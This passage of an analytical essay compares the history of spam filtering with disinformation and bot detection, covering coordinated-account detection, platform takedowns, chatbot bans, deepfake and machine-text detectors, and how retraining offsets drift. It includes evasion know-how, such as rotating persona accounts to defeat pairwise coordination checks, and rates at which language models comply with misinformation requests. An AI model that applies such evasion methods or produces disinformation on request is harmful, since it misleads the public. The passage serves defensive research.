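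Suppose spammers break even when they send 100 messages to each inbox, and that halving the spam in an inbox makes each remaining message earn four times as much. A new filter then blocks half of all spam. Each message sent now has half the chance of arriving but earns four times as much if it does, so its expected return doubles. More spammers join until they are sending about 141 messages to each inbox, of which about 71 arrive. The filter increases the spam sent by 41% and reduces the spam delivered by 29%.

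The result depends on how much crowding reduces the value of each spam message. If halving the spam in an inbox only doubled the value of each remaining message, spammers would still send 100. If halving it didn't change that value, the filter would make spam unprofitable and drive spammers out. Plice and colleagues rely on economic models and on reports that spam was increasing at the time, but the increase could have had other causes. Even if they are right about the volume, the filter in the example still protects users.

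Their argument also weakens the case for enforcement. They expect newcomers to replace any spammers put out of business, and they criticise blocklists because spammers can use them to learn, for free, which servers are no longer useful. They recommend deceiving spammers instead, for example with large numbers of fake inboxes that reply to spam and waste the sender's time.

How much credit sender checks and enforcement deserve therefore depends on what "contained" means. Filters, including those that used reputations, kept spam out of inboxes, while enforcement reduced how much spammers sent, at least for a few months.

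### Detecting accounts that act together

On social media, the nearest equivalent to checking a sender's domain is examining the account behind a post. Researchers have worked on this since 2010, mainly to find social bots, which are automated accounts that imitate people. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) shows that bot developers adapted much as spammers did.

The first detectors classified accounts one at a time. This worked well on fake followers, which people could buy for as little as $12 per 1,000 to look popular. Such accounts did little besides follow others, and a classifier with only 19 features could detect them. From about 2011, researchers found bots with more connections and more varied posts. Chao Yang and colleagues built a classifier for this second wave, and it worked until a third wave appeared around 2016.

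Cresci reports that platforms removed 60% of older bots but only 5% of newer ones, perhaps only because they had had longer to find the older ones. But in a crowdsourced experiment, hundreds of experienced social media users also recognised older bots more often, 91% of the time compared with 24% for newer ones.

Researchers responded by looking for groups of accounts under common control. By 2018, new group detectors outnumbered new detectors of single accounts. One method encodes each account's history as a string of letters, such as P for a post, R for a reply and S for a share, and looks for long sequences that many accounts have in common. If people chose among the three actions at random, an account's chance of matching a given sequence of 20 actions would be about 1 in 3.5 billion. Real people are more predictable, but hundreds of accounts with the same long sequence would still be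 suspicious.

An operator can evade this test by adding a few random actions to each account, but other signals are harder to remove. To make a post look popular, 300 accounts all have to promote it while people are still paying attention to it. Spreading their activity over a month would hide the coordination but also make it useless. Coordination is similar to the link in a spam message, which the spammer can't remove without making the message useless.

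But honest people also coordinate. Supporters of a political party or a football club may share the same post within minutes of each other, whereas almost nobody has an innocent reason to send mail through thousands of hijacked computers. Cresci says researchers had yet to propose and evaluate an automatic way to tell authentic coordination from inauthentic coordination. A platform can also use private evidence, such as shared devices and login patterns, but an outside researcher usually can't.

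Cresci also describes detection as reactive, since researchers build a new detector only after they notice a new kind of bot. Examining groups of accounts instead of single accounts gave defenders better evidence, but it did not end that cycle.

### Takedowns and how to judge them

A platform that finds such a group can suspend all its accounts at once. In August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm, including about 200 that posted about American AI and energy policy. The Axios report *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) cited the announcement as evidence that Chinese propaganda had "infiltrated American circles".

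*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) describes how Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, looked for the bots' audience. He searched an archive of suspended accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag in X's screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. He thinks X probably suspended the accounts before they could gain any followers.

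If so, X's detection may have worked very well. But the accounts might also have failed without any help from X, and the lack of engagement is consistent with both explanations. Older data make the second one plausible. In 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks it had linked to China and Iran. DiResta (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that the networks clearly had time to post a great deal, producing 705,864 tweets, but 592,333 of these, or 84%, received no likes. DiResta warns against treating evidence of effort as evidence of impact, and a count of suspended accounts is evidence of effort by both the operators and the platform.

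Recent news reports still give counts of removed accounts. *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (The News International, 2026) covers X's removal of accounts that posted automated replies. *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) covers suspensions of accounts allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia before the American midterm elections. Neither number measures how many similar accounts X missed.

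An operator may still have plenty of accounts after a large takedown. Zhang (2026), in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, an Epoch Times article, notes that Twitter had suspended a network of about the same size in 2019. Zhang also quotes Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, as saying in January 2026 that the Chinese government had 5 to 10 million accounts registered before he restricted sign-ups. If Bier was right, 200,000 accounts would be 2% to 4% of the total. His figure is only an assertion, and the Epoch Times is strongly opposed to the Chinese Communist Party. But Gmail faced the same general problem when stricter sign-up checks raised the price of new accounts and spammers went looking for existing ones.

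Platforms also have trouble showing that a state is responsible. DiResta, who used to analyse takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, explains that a platform may conclude from IP addresses, devices and login patterns that a network operates from China, but can't always tell who runs it or whether the government directed it. Twitter used to share its data so that outsiders could check such conclusions, but X named no accounts in its announcement.

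### Bans by AI developers

AI developers can sometimes see an operation before it posts anything, because its operators ask a chatbot to write the posts. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a banned cluster of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The operators asked ChatGPT for comic strips about electricity prices, and likely inauthentic accounts then posted the images on X. One of their hashtags was "capacityauction", which Linvill later searched for, so OpenAI and X were probably looking at the same campaign.

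OpenAI checks how its own accounts are used, including the prompts, which gave it information that X didn't have. The operators had also uploaded or edited internal reports that discussed how Facebook detects coordination and recommended having backup accounts and keeping the accounts' activity separate. A platform could use this information to look for less obvious links between accounts.

There is much less evidence that the ban hindered the operation. According to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), OpenAI found that the operation's campaigns had gained little traction online. The "capacityauction" posts date from January, and OpenAI published its findings in June. X may already have suspended the accounts behind the posts.

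A banned operator can also switch to another model. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia tried to get eight models to produce misinformation. Claude 4 Sonnet complied with 5.75% of the attempts and DeepSeek-R1 with 74.25%. An open model with its safety training removed complied with 80%. Operators can run such a model on their own computers, where no developer can read the prompts or close the account. Bans therefore work best against operators who prefer the convenience of a commercial service, as some evidently do.

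### Signed photographs and videos

Provenance standards apply an idea like DKIM's to media. The best known comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits. Other software can verify the signature and check whether the file still matches the record.

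The check doesn't establish whether the file represents events accurately. A genuine photograph of an old protest can carry a valid record and a false caption. A missing record is also weak evidence, because most genuine photographs never had one and a screenshot removes it. A bank can use DMARC to ask receivers to reject unsigned mail in its name, but nobody can declare that every unsigned photograph of a war is fake.

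Signed media could still help a newspaper prove whether a video with its logo is its own, which would be useful against operations that imitate news sites. Researchers have done little to measure whether provenance records reduce the spread of disinformation, and, as with DMARC, adoption alone would be a poor measure.

### Pseudonyms and borrowed voices

Email providers can require an accountable domain without asking for the sender's name, because the company that runs the domain answers for its users. On a social platform, the account is often the only identity, and many people have good reasons to stay anonymous. OpenAI's case includes attempts to harass Li Ying, a Chinese dissident who posts as "Teacher Li". Requiring everyone to prove who they are would inconvenience his harassers but also endanger his supporters. Hearn acknowledges a similar problem with phone verification, since a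 government could use it to identify the owner of an email account.

A second difference is more damaging to the analogy, because a planted story can persuade its readers to pass it on and a spam message usually doesn't. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interview Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren about Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invented stories about Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The operators first placed a story online, then used influencers to introduce it to communities that wanted to believe it. After that, real people repeated it, often without knowing where it had come from.

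Linvill and Warren measured this by counting posts that contained unusual words from the campaign's stories. Before the campaign, practically nobody mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together, and it was hard to repeat the story about his wife's jewellery without using the word "Cartier". They followed 11 such stories over a year and a half. In the week after it appeared, a story accounted for an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy on X. The counts show that the campaign changed what people were talking about, but not how many of them believed the stories, since someone debunking the jewellery story would also write "Cartier".

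When X suspended 200,000 bot farm accounts, it may have removed almost no audience, whereas Storm-1516 reached a large audience with help from accounts that no sender check should flag. A platform could stop such a story by identifying the first accounts to post it, but only if it acted before real users took over spreading it. Hearn thought even a three-minute update time was too slow for a spam reputation system. Removing the original accounts an hour after they plant a story may accomplish very little.

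### Accounts run by language models

Language models remove some of the evidence that account detectors use. Older bot networks repeated the same messages because writing new ones took work. A model can give every account its own style and biography, and have the accounts argue with one another. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia describe a cluster of five such characters in a campaign against heart medicine. Among them, "CardioTruthMD" raises a concern, "AnxiousPatientSarah" is frightened by it, and "ScienceFirstTom" asks sceptical questions for the others to answer.

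Their seven-day example ends with more than 85,000 users reached and 347 real people repeating the campaign's claims. These figures come from a walkthrough of how such a system would work, so they are much weaker evidence than data from a network that a platform had caught. The cases that OpenAI and X reported in 2026 show less independence. OpenAI's operators used ChatGPT for comments, images and code to automate logins, but people still wrote reports and planned the work. The 42,000 accounts that X removed were automated, but the company announced a campaign against spam and fake engagement, not the discovery of a state operation.

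Accounts with varied writing and invented personalities still need to appear together. If the same five characters took part in 20 discussions, a platform would see every pair of them meet 20 times. An operator with 300 accounts could instead choose five at random for each discussion. Those accounts form 44,850 possible pairs, so on average fewer than one pair would meet more than once over the 20 discussions. The platform would then need other evidence, such as shared devices, internet connections or registration dates, but the reports that OpenAI found advised operators to keep their accounts separate.

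In this example, having 300 accounts instead of five protects the operator, whether people or language models wrote the posts. At the price Hearn gives for Gmail accounts, about $100 per 1,000, the other 295 would cost about $30. They would cost much more if each needed its own phone, connection and months of believable activity. Sender signals do not end the arms race, but they let the defender influence how much the opponent's next move costs.

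## How much accuracy disinformation detectors lose, and whether retraining restores it

The three readings of the spam record lead to different predictions about how a disinformation detector's accuracy changes over time. If detectors can keep up, retraining should restore most of the accuracy they lose. If disinformation is getting better at imitating genuine posts, each retraining should restore less than the last. And if checking senders was the main reason spam filtering worked, detectors that look at who is posting, and together with whom, should lose less accuracy than detectors that only read the text.

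Disinformation detectors, like SpamAssassin's releases, age quickly by some measures and slowly by others, because the result depends on what changed between training and testing. Testing a detector on items that somebody has altered to get past it measures adversarial drift directly. Testing it on later material measures mostly natural drift, along with anything operators did in response to the platforms' own detectors. Testing it on material from an unfamiliar source measures neither, because a newly released detector might have failed on that material too.

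### News stories and ordinary posts

News changes fast enough to make a classifier less accurate even when nobody is trying to fool it. *Weak Supervision for Fake News Detection via Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared a fake news detector's performance on articles from two periods and found that the articles' features differed significantly between them. Readers' reports about fake articles changed much less, and labels based on those reports stayed about as accurate. Reports are therefore a more durable signal than wording, but a platform receives them only after people have read the article.

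*Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2025) measured natural drift on social media, though for an easier task than detecting disinformation. It tested three ready-made sentiment models on 9,874 tweets about COVID-19 and 2,405 Reddit posts about the 2020 American election. Accuracy averaged 73% on the tweets and 81% on the Reddit posts, but fell by as much as 23.4% at the height of the pandemic and 15.6% in election week. Hardly anyone gains by fooling a sentiment model, so opponents probably did not cause these losses.

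Those are the worst periods, however, and the effect sizes that Bansal and Gangwani report for the whole data are small. They also say both that the tweets run from January to June 2020 and that they cover more than 390 days, so it is hard to tell how quickly accuracy fell. The timing of the losses may matter more than their average size. Elections and breaking news set off nearly half of the incidents that the EEAS recorded, so a disinformation detector with the same weakness would lose the most accuracy during operators' busiest periods.

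*FakeSpotter* compares this kind of contest to antimicrobial resistance, in which each new drug favours the microbes that survive it. The paper assumes that the features that make a story go viral change more slowly than the stories themselves. That is plausible, but true stories go viral too, so a detector built on those features would still need another way to tell which ones are false.

### Accounts run by states

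Twitter used to publish archives of accounts it had linked to governments, and these allow a more direct test. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, used 20 campaigns Twitter disclosed between October 2018 and February 2021, from countries including Russia, Iran and China. They trained detectors on 12 campaigns and kept eight for testing. For comparison, they added ordinary accounts that discussed the same topics and posted about as often. They tested six published detectors and their own, IO-AI.

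They score each detector by its macro F1. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for operation accounts and ordinary accounts. A perfect detector scores 1. Half of the accounts in each test belonged to operations, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The table shows four of the published detectors and two versions of IO-AI.

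| Detector | Same campaigns | Known actor, later campaign | New actor | New actor, later period | Simulated evasive operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (text only) | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Random forest (statistics on each account's behaviour) | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Fused graph (similarities between accounts) | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| IOHunter (text and links between accounts) | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
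| IO-AI, trained on archives only | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| IO-AI, also trained against simulated operators | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

On later campaigns by actors in the training data, the text-only detector lost 22 points, while IOHunter lost 9. This fits the prediction that sender signals stay useful longer than content. But the random forest, which used the behavior of individual accounts and no text, did worst in every column. Evidence about how accounts relate to one another held up better than evidence about how each account behaves.

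The loss on later campaigns is mostly natural drift, though an unknown part of it is adversarial. All six published detectors did worse on a new actor than on a later campaign by a familiar one. The text-only detector fell to 0.52 on new actors because it had learned what particular operations looked like. It would have done badly on an unfamiliar actor at any time, so the fall doesn't measure ageing.

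A detector can catch most of the accounts in one operation and miss most of those in another from the same country. Tian and Rizoiu tested the archive-trained version of IO-AI on complete archives, with the threshold set so that it would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary accounts. It caught 90% of the accounts in the 2018 archive of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company known for its troll accounts, and 76% of those in a 2020 IRA archive. It caught only 42% of the accounts belonging to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, which mostly wrote original posts and seldom retweeted. Training against simulated operators raised the GRU figure to 73%. The 2020 IRA archive contains just five accounts and the GRU archive 51, so their percentages are rough.

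Tian and Rizoiu also devised a way to predict such failures by measuring how differently two groups of accounts behave. Across 18 pairs of groups, detectors tended to do worse when the groups' behavior differed more. But by this measure the GRU was the group most similar to the IRA, and the archive-trained detector missed GRU accounts most often. A platform that used the measure to prioritize operations would have ranked the GRU near the bottom.

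Only the last column of the table measures adversarial drift, and the operators in it are computer programs. The archive-trained IO-AI scored 0.28 against them, lower than the 0.33 it would have got by flagging nobody. The detector does better in another table in the paper, where it misses 43% of the simulated operators and wrongly flags 12% of ordinary accounts, which works out to a macro F1 of about 0.72. That is higher than its score against any of the three groups of simulated operators separately, so it is hard to say how much accuracy it lost. Training against simulated operators helped in both tables. In the second, it cut the share missed to 15%, with slightly fewer false alarms.

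These are the developers' own scores, and they come from tests against opponents used in IO-AI's training. Tian and Rizoiu therefore ran a harder test in which new simulated operators practised against the finished detector, which could no longer learn. The detector missed 18% to 23% of them. That is encouraging, but a government could practise for longer than the 100 rounds these operators had, and could change much more than the few aspects of posting they were able to vary.

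Adaptation can make an operator easier to catch. When the simulated operators sought only reactions, a fixed detector's score against them rose from 0.73 to 0.92, because they learned the rapid, emotional retweeting that had exposed earlier campaigns. Operators that sought both reactions and safety from detection drew more predicted reactions than those that sought only safety, but two of the three groups lost much of the safety they had gained. The third, which had practised evasion beforehand, lost very little.

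### Machine-written posts

A detector of machine-made text may face a new generator even when the opponent does nothing clever. Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic tested this on short news-like posts (*LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, 2024). They took the first 500 characters of CNN articles and had language models write alternatives that began with the same ten words. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the human-written texts.

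One of the detectors came from OpenAI, which had trained it to recognise text from GPT-2, a 2019 model. It caught 57% of posts by Zephyr, a newer open model, while the other detectors caught 86% to 95%. The low score is weak evidence of natural drift over about five years, because the same detector had a 99% detection rate on a different benchmark, which used BBC articles and a closely related language model. Two reasonable tests of one detector thus differ by 42 points, so comparing scores from different tests shows very little about ageing.

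Simple changes in how machine-made posts were produced cut the detection rate of Fast-DetectGPT, an open-source detector, from 86% to as little as 24%, and that of GPTZero, a commercial one, from 88% to 54%. Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues trained a detector on text from three language models, and its detection rate never fell below 84%, although its training data included none of these changes. That rate alone doesn't show that the detector solves the problem, because it doesn't count human-written posts wrongly flagged as machine-made.

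They then ran the detectors on 10,000 human-written BBC articles. Their robust detector wrongly flagged 40% of them, compared with 6% of the CNN texts. Fast-DetectGPT, which needs no training on examples, stayed at 5%, and GPTZero went from 7% to 10%. The robust detector had apparently learned what CNN's prose looks like and flagged text that differed from it, much as the spam filter trained on mail from 2010 flagged most of the linguists' legitimate messages. The BBC articles had not been altered to fool the detectors, and their age was not the issue. Although the robust detector resists evasion, it would be of little use to a platform whose users don't write like CNN.

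More recently, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) described a similar problem in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*. They write that detectors of AI-generated content often fail in real use, mainly because developers lack examples whose origin they know for certain. To address this, they built a multilingual dataset that pairs messages from real social media users with AI imitations. Pairing should help prevent the CNN problem, since a detector can't succeed by learning which topics or users are more common among the real or the AI messages. The dataset's usefulness still depends on how closely the imitations resemble what operators post.

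### Deepfakes and newer generators

A deepfake detector goes out of date when companies release new image and video generators. Companies do this to produce better output, not to beat detectors, so most of the resulting drift is natural. Forgers add an adversarial element when they choose whichever generator currently evades detection.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) summarises results from Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of media that circulated on social networks in 2024. The leading open-source detectors lost 45% to 50% of the AUC they had achieved on academic benchmarks. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector that starts near 1 and loses half does about as well as guessing. The best open-source model scored 0.56 on images and 0.63 on video.

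Media from social networks differ from laboratory collections in many ways besides date, including how often people have compressed and re-edited them, so age alone does not account for this loss. Retraining on part of the new collection recovered more of the lost accuracy for video than for images. It raised the video model's AUC from 0.63 to 0.82. The best retrained image model reached only 0.73, while one commercial detector scored 0.90 on images.

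Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, which sells a deepfake detector, and most of their paper evaluates that product. BitMind runs a competition in which some participants submit detectors and others submit synthetic media, and it uses the results to update its own models. To measure the benefit, Miyachi and Uys tested three successive versions on media from generators that were not in the training data of the oldest version, which was frozen on 7 November 2025. On images, AUC rose from 0.842 for that version to 0.891 for the January 2026 version and 0.902 for the April version. On video, it rose from 0.864 to 0.904 and then 0.936.

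These gains show that updating helped, but not how much accuracy the old model had lost, because there is no matching score from before the new generators appeared. The later versions had also been trained on other output from those generators, and their design may have changed along with their data. The test measures how much of the gap an update can close once examples of the new forgeries are available.

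In a second test, Miyachi and Uys ran the April versions on media that competitors produced in late June and early July. The image model caught 92.3% of 16,068 fake images and the video model caught 80.0% of 17,039 fake videos, and neither rate changed much over the three weeks. The competition rewards participants for fooling detectors, so the test includes some adversarial pressure. But it covers only three weeks, includes no genuine media, and has no April score for comparison.

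To its credit, the company also published less flattering numbers. On the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos, its model had an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.79 for the best commercial rival, but it caught only 24% of the fakes when the threshold was set to flag 1% of genuine videos. A platform could regain several points of AUC by retraining and still have a detector that misses most fakes at an acceptable false-positive rate.

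Training on current forgeries can also leave a detector weak on older ones, so a disinformation operator might evade a newly updated detector by using software from a decade ago. BitMind's image model scored 0.811 on FaceForensics++, a collection of face-swap videos, and only 0.674 on individual frames from DFDC, another such collection. Miyachi and Uys attribute this partly to training data dominated by newer kinds of forgery. A separate BitMind model for videos of faces scored 0.947 on a checked subset of DFDC, so the old forgeries were still detectable. SpamAssassin's 2009 release may have had a similar weakness.

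### Evidence checkers and repeated attempts

Evidence checkers should suffer less from natural drift than style classifiers because they can look up new facts, but they can still fail when a claim is reworded. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewritten claims evaded modern evidence-checking systems about 20% to 40% of the time and an older system 97% of the time. A defence designed around the successful rewrites cut evasion by up to 65%. If the full 65% cut applied to the modern system that failed most often, its evasion rate would fall from 40% to 14%.

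No time passed in that experiment, so it measures adversarial drift alone. The difference between the old and new systems suggests that better designs can remove much of the weakness. But the defence was based on patterns in attacks that had already worked, and an opponent who knew about it would look for attacks that don't fit those patterns.

Evidence checking also has a cost that accuracy scores don't measure. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models write 5,880 false or misleading articles and used AI agents to check such material. Checking cost 3 to 169 times as much as writing, and some claims could not be verified without an expert or access to private data. A checker could therefore stay just as accurate and still fall behind if the number of claims grew faster than the budget for checking them.

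Opponents who can keep trying soon find a weakness. *EvoHarmBench* (2026), a test of content moderation models, found that evasion rose quickly over the first few rounds and then levelled off, so persistence has limits against that kind of model. The quick rise matters more for planning a retraining schedule. If opponents can evade a detector after a few attempts and its owner retrains it monthly, the detector is weakened for most of each month.

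### What retraining restores

The best evidence on natural drift comes from an experiment in Tian and Rizoiu's study, which tested detectors on operations from 2021 with and without training data from 2020. Adding that year of data raised the score of the IO-AI version trained only on archives from 0.55, which is nearly useless, to 0.74, which is mediocre.

The version that also trained against simulated operators scored 0.79 without the 2020 data and 0.86 with them. Training against simulated operators raised the score more than adding the 2020 data did, and it made the detector less dependent on recent examples. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that detectors can keep up, but it comes from few operations. Only three of the 20 campaigns date from 2021, all from Russia or Iran. The archives also end before operators could cheaply generate fluent text.

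To counter adversarial drift, developers can have people, instead of an attack program, look for a detector's weaknesses. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) did this with a classifier of offensive language. In each of three rounds, people wrote 1,000 examples meant to get past the current version, and the developers then trained a new version on the examples from all rounds so far. Keeping the old examples guards against the return of old tricks, which was a problem for the classifier in the 2004 spam game.

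Later results suggest that this kind of training works against the attacks it prepares for. *CogniDir* (2025) reports that its training method cut the average success of hostile comments in misleading fake news detectors by 45%. Like IO-AI's scores, that figure comes from the method's own developers. Such figures show that one round of retraining can undo much of the damage from one kind of attack, but they don't cover the opponent's response. They therefore can't confirm or refute the pessimists' prediction, which concerns the fifth or tenth retraining.

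### Longer records from malware and botnets

Malware researchers have followed detectors for longer, and often know exactly which items are malicious. Many botnets find their controllers by generating lists of domain names, so that defenders can't cut them off by blocking one address. *DRIFT* (Lee, Jung and Jeong, 2026) tested three detectors of such names on data from 2017 to 2025. The study trained a copy of each detector on one year's names, tested it on every later year, and repeated this for different starting years.

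Miss rates rose sharply as the gap between training and testing grew. Detectors trained on data from 2023 began with relatively low error rates but deteriorated within one or two years. Lee and colleagues conclude that yearly retraining brings only short-lived improvement. They are proposing a rival detector, so they have a reason to stress the weakness of existing ones.

Their results also allow a more hopeful interpretation. If a newly trained detector still did well in the seventh year of the contest, retraining still worked, and the owner just had to keep doing it. Part of the recent deterioration may also come from the dataset. It contained 81 families of name-generating software up to 2023 and 148 up to 2024, so a detector trained on data from 2023 faced an unusually large change the following year.

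False positives also rose, which helps separate the two kinds of drift. Botnet operators do not choose the names of legitimate websites, so an increase in wrongly flagged sites is natural drift. Roughly a third of the million most popular domains change in a year. Lee and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged "jgpnis", the domain of a Serbian city's public transport company, because the abbreviation looked like random letters. The rise in misses comes mostly from the botnets, whose developers keep writing new generators.

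A detector can also start raising an unacceptable number of false alarms while its overall accuracy still looks excellent. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) followed malware detection over 14 months, and AUC stayed above 0.998 throughout. The threshold was meant to flag 0.1% of legitimate files, but the actual rate rose to up to 0.62%, or 6,200 false alarms per million legitimate files instead of 1,000. Monthly retraining mostly restored the intended rate.

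This happens because AUC averages over all thresholds, while a platform uses only one. A small shift in the scores of legitimate items hardly affects the average, but it can push many of those items over a threshold set at the extreme end of the range. Someone monitoring a disinformation detector by its AUC could miss the rise in false positives until users complained. Monitoring the false positive rate requires a steady supply of posts known to be legitimate, which is harder to get than a supply of legitimate software.

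Canale also tested detection rules against entirely new attacks, this time in a simulated company network. He tuned the rules on 16 types of attack and tested them on ten others. The share of attacks they caught fell from 85% to 22%, and more elaborate methods lost about as much. He didn't tune rules on the later attacks for comparison, so some of those attacks may simply have been harder to detect. Still, the result resembles the drop in accuracy when text-only detectors were applied to a new state actor, and in neither case had the opponent reacted to the detector.

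*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) compared several retraining strategies on two malware datasets. Detection held up better when an update preserved the links between particular features and malicious software, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.72. The correlations do not prove causation, but they suggest that what is updated matters as well as how much. For a disinformation detector, that could mean replacing last month's slogans quickly while keeping evidence of how accounts work together.

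### The measurements so far and the one that is missing

The table below collects the clearest comparisons. A dash means the study gives no matching figure. The last column shows the result after retraining or another defence.

| Detector | What changed | Kind of drift | Before | After | With retraining or defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only detector of state accounts (Tian and Rizoiu) | Later campaigns, known actors | Mostly natural | F1 0.88 | 0.66 | – |
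| IO-AI, archives only (Tian and Rizoiu, developers) | Tested on 2021 without data from 2020 | Mostly natural | – | F1 0.55 | 0.74 |
| IO-AI, archives only (Tian and Rizoiu, developers) | Simulated evasive operators | Adversarial | F1 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues) | Simple evasion | Adversarial | 86% caught | 24% | – |
| BitMind image detector (Miyachi and Uys, developers) | New generators | Mostly natural | – | AUC 0.842 | 0.902 |
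| Modern evidence checkers (Bethany and colleagues) | Rewritten claims | Adversarial | – | 20–40% evaded | Evasion cut by up to 65% |
| Malware detector (Canale) | 14 months of new files | Natural | 0.1% false positives | Up to 0.62% | Mostly restored |

Retraining recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy wherever these studies tested it, which is evidence against the claim that detectors are already beyond repair. But the adversarial losses come from experiments in which the opponent was a program or a research team, and most of the recoveries were reported by researchers testing their own methods. None of the rows covers a government reacting to a detector in real use.

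Many datasets cannot show whether detectors lose accuracy as data changes over time. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that most security benchmarks have no usable time axis, and that a single snapshot cannot reveal this drift however researchers divide it. Malware researchers have begun to build collections that span several years so that they can measure it. Wei and colleagues want misinformation researchers to move beyond fixed accuracy scores too, and to measure the risk that remains when defenders have a limited budget.

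The missing measurement is a multi-year record of how a deployed detector performs against a known state operation. Doppelganger would be a suitable subject because Meta has followed it since 2022 and knows many of its accounts. Meta could keep a copy of each version of its detector and run them all every month on the operation's posts and on a random sample of other posts checked by hand. The sample would show whether false positives were rising and might turn up posts from the operation that every version had missed.

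Such a record could also separate the two kinds of drift if Meta trained a second detector on different features and never used it to block anything. Suppose both detectors catch 80% of the operation's posts at first, and a year later the deployed one catches 50% and the unused one 70%. About 10 points of the loss would then come from natural drift and the other 20 from the operators' response. This would underestimate the operators' part if the tricks that beat the deployed detector also worked on the unused one. Outside researchers can't run this experiment because they don't have the detector or the posts it blocked.

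## Whether state actors face the costs that limited spammers

An operator who keeps losing posts or accounts to a detector must decide whether evading it is worth the effort. Researchers have estimated spammers' potential gains in dollars, but the gains of a government or its contractors are much harder to estimate that way. What we can learn from spam therefore depends on what these actors weigh instead of profit.

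### What a spammer earned

Spammers don't publish financial accounts, so for *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated a working spam operation, the Storm botnet. Its operators sent their orders through hijacked computers, which relayed them to the machines that sent the mail. The researchers ran several of these relays and changed the links in the spam that passed through, so that people who clicked reached harmless copies of the spammers' sites. One copy, of an online pharmacy, recorded attempts to buy but took no payment.

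Over 26 days, the relays passed on orders to send pharmacy spam to almost 350 million addresses. About 10,500 people visited the site, or one for every 33,000 messages, and 28 tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million. Their purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, which is less than $8 per million messages. Spam-for-hire services charged about $80 per million, so Kanich and colleagues infer that the botnet's owners were probably selling the drugs themselves. They guess that running the botnet cost about as much as two or three good programmers, and that profits may have been thin enough for new defences to hurt. They warn against applying their figures to other spam.

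Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. A 2012 blog post of the same name by their journal's editor puts the volume at about 100 billion messages a day. These figures imply revenue of about $5.50 per million messages. That is close to the Storm result, but Rao and Reiley also relied on infiltration studies, so it isn't independent confirmation.

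They also estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about a hundred times the senders' revenue. Spammers' income is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do, but it limits what they can spend on evading filters.

A filter could make the pharmacy campaign unprofitable even if it missed most of the messages. Suppose the spammer keeps half of the $2,732, or $1,366, and spends $900 (an invented figure) on sending the messages, which leaves a profit of $466. If a new filter blocks half of the messages that used to arrive, he can expect 14 sales instead of 28. His share falls to $683, and he loses $217. In this example, blocking just over a third of those messages is enough to remove his profit.

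The spammer could try to make up the loss by sending twice as many messages, and Kanich and colleagues note that filters did push spammers to send more. That works if extra messages cost almost nothing, but less well if he needs new computers to send them because his old ones are blocklisted. A single blocklist included 81% of the Storm machines that reported on their deliveries.

Storm also spread its own malicious software through fake greeting cards, which required people to run a program but not to pay for anything. The researchers substituted a harmless program, and 541 people ran it. That was about one for every 226,000 messages, or 55 times the rate for attempted drug purchases. A false story takes even less effort, since people can read it or pass it on in a moment.

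### What takes the place of profit

A government that pays for a false story usually isn't selling anything. It may want people to read the story or a politician to react to it, and the contractor who spreads it may mainly want the contract renewed. In the 2004 spam game, an opponent disguises its material only when the disguise costs less than the opponent gains by getting through, and that rule still applies.

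Suppose a disguise costs $3,000 and works until the detector is next retrained. The spammer can run five campaigns in that time, each with the $466 profit from the example above, for a total of $2,330. A contractor has a $50,000 contract up for renewal, and evading the detector improves the chance of keeping it. How much depends on what the client measures. All the figures in the table are illustrative.

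| Operator | Gain from evading the detector | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer | 5 × $466 = $2,330 | $3,000 | No |
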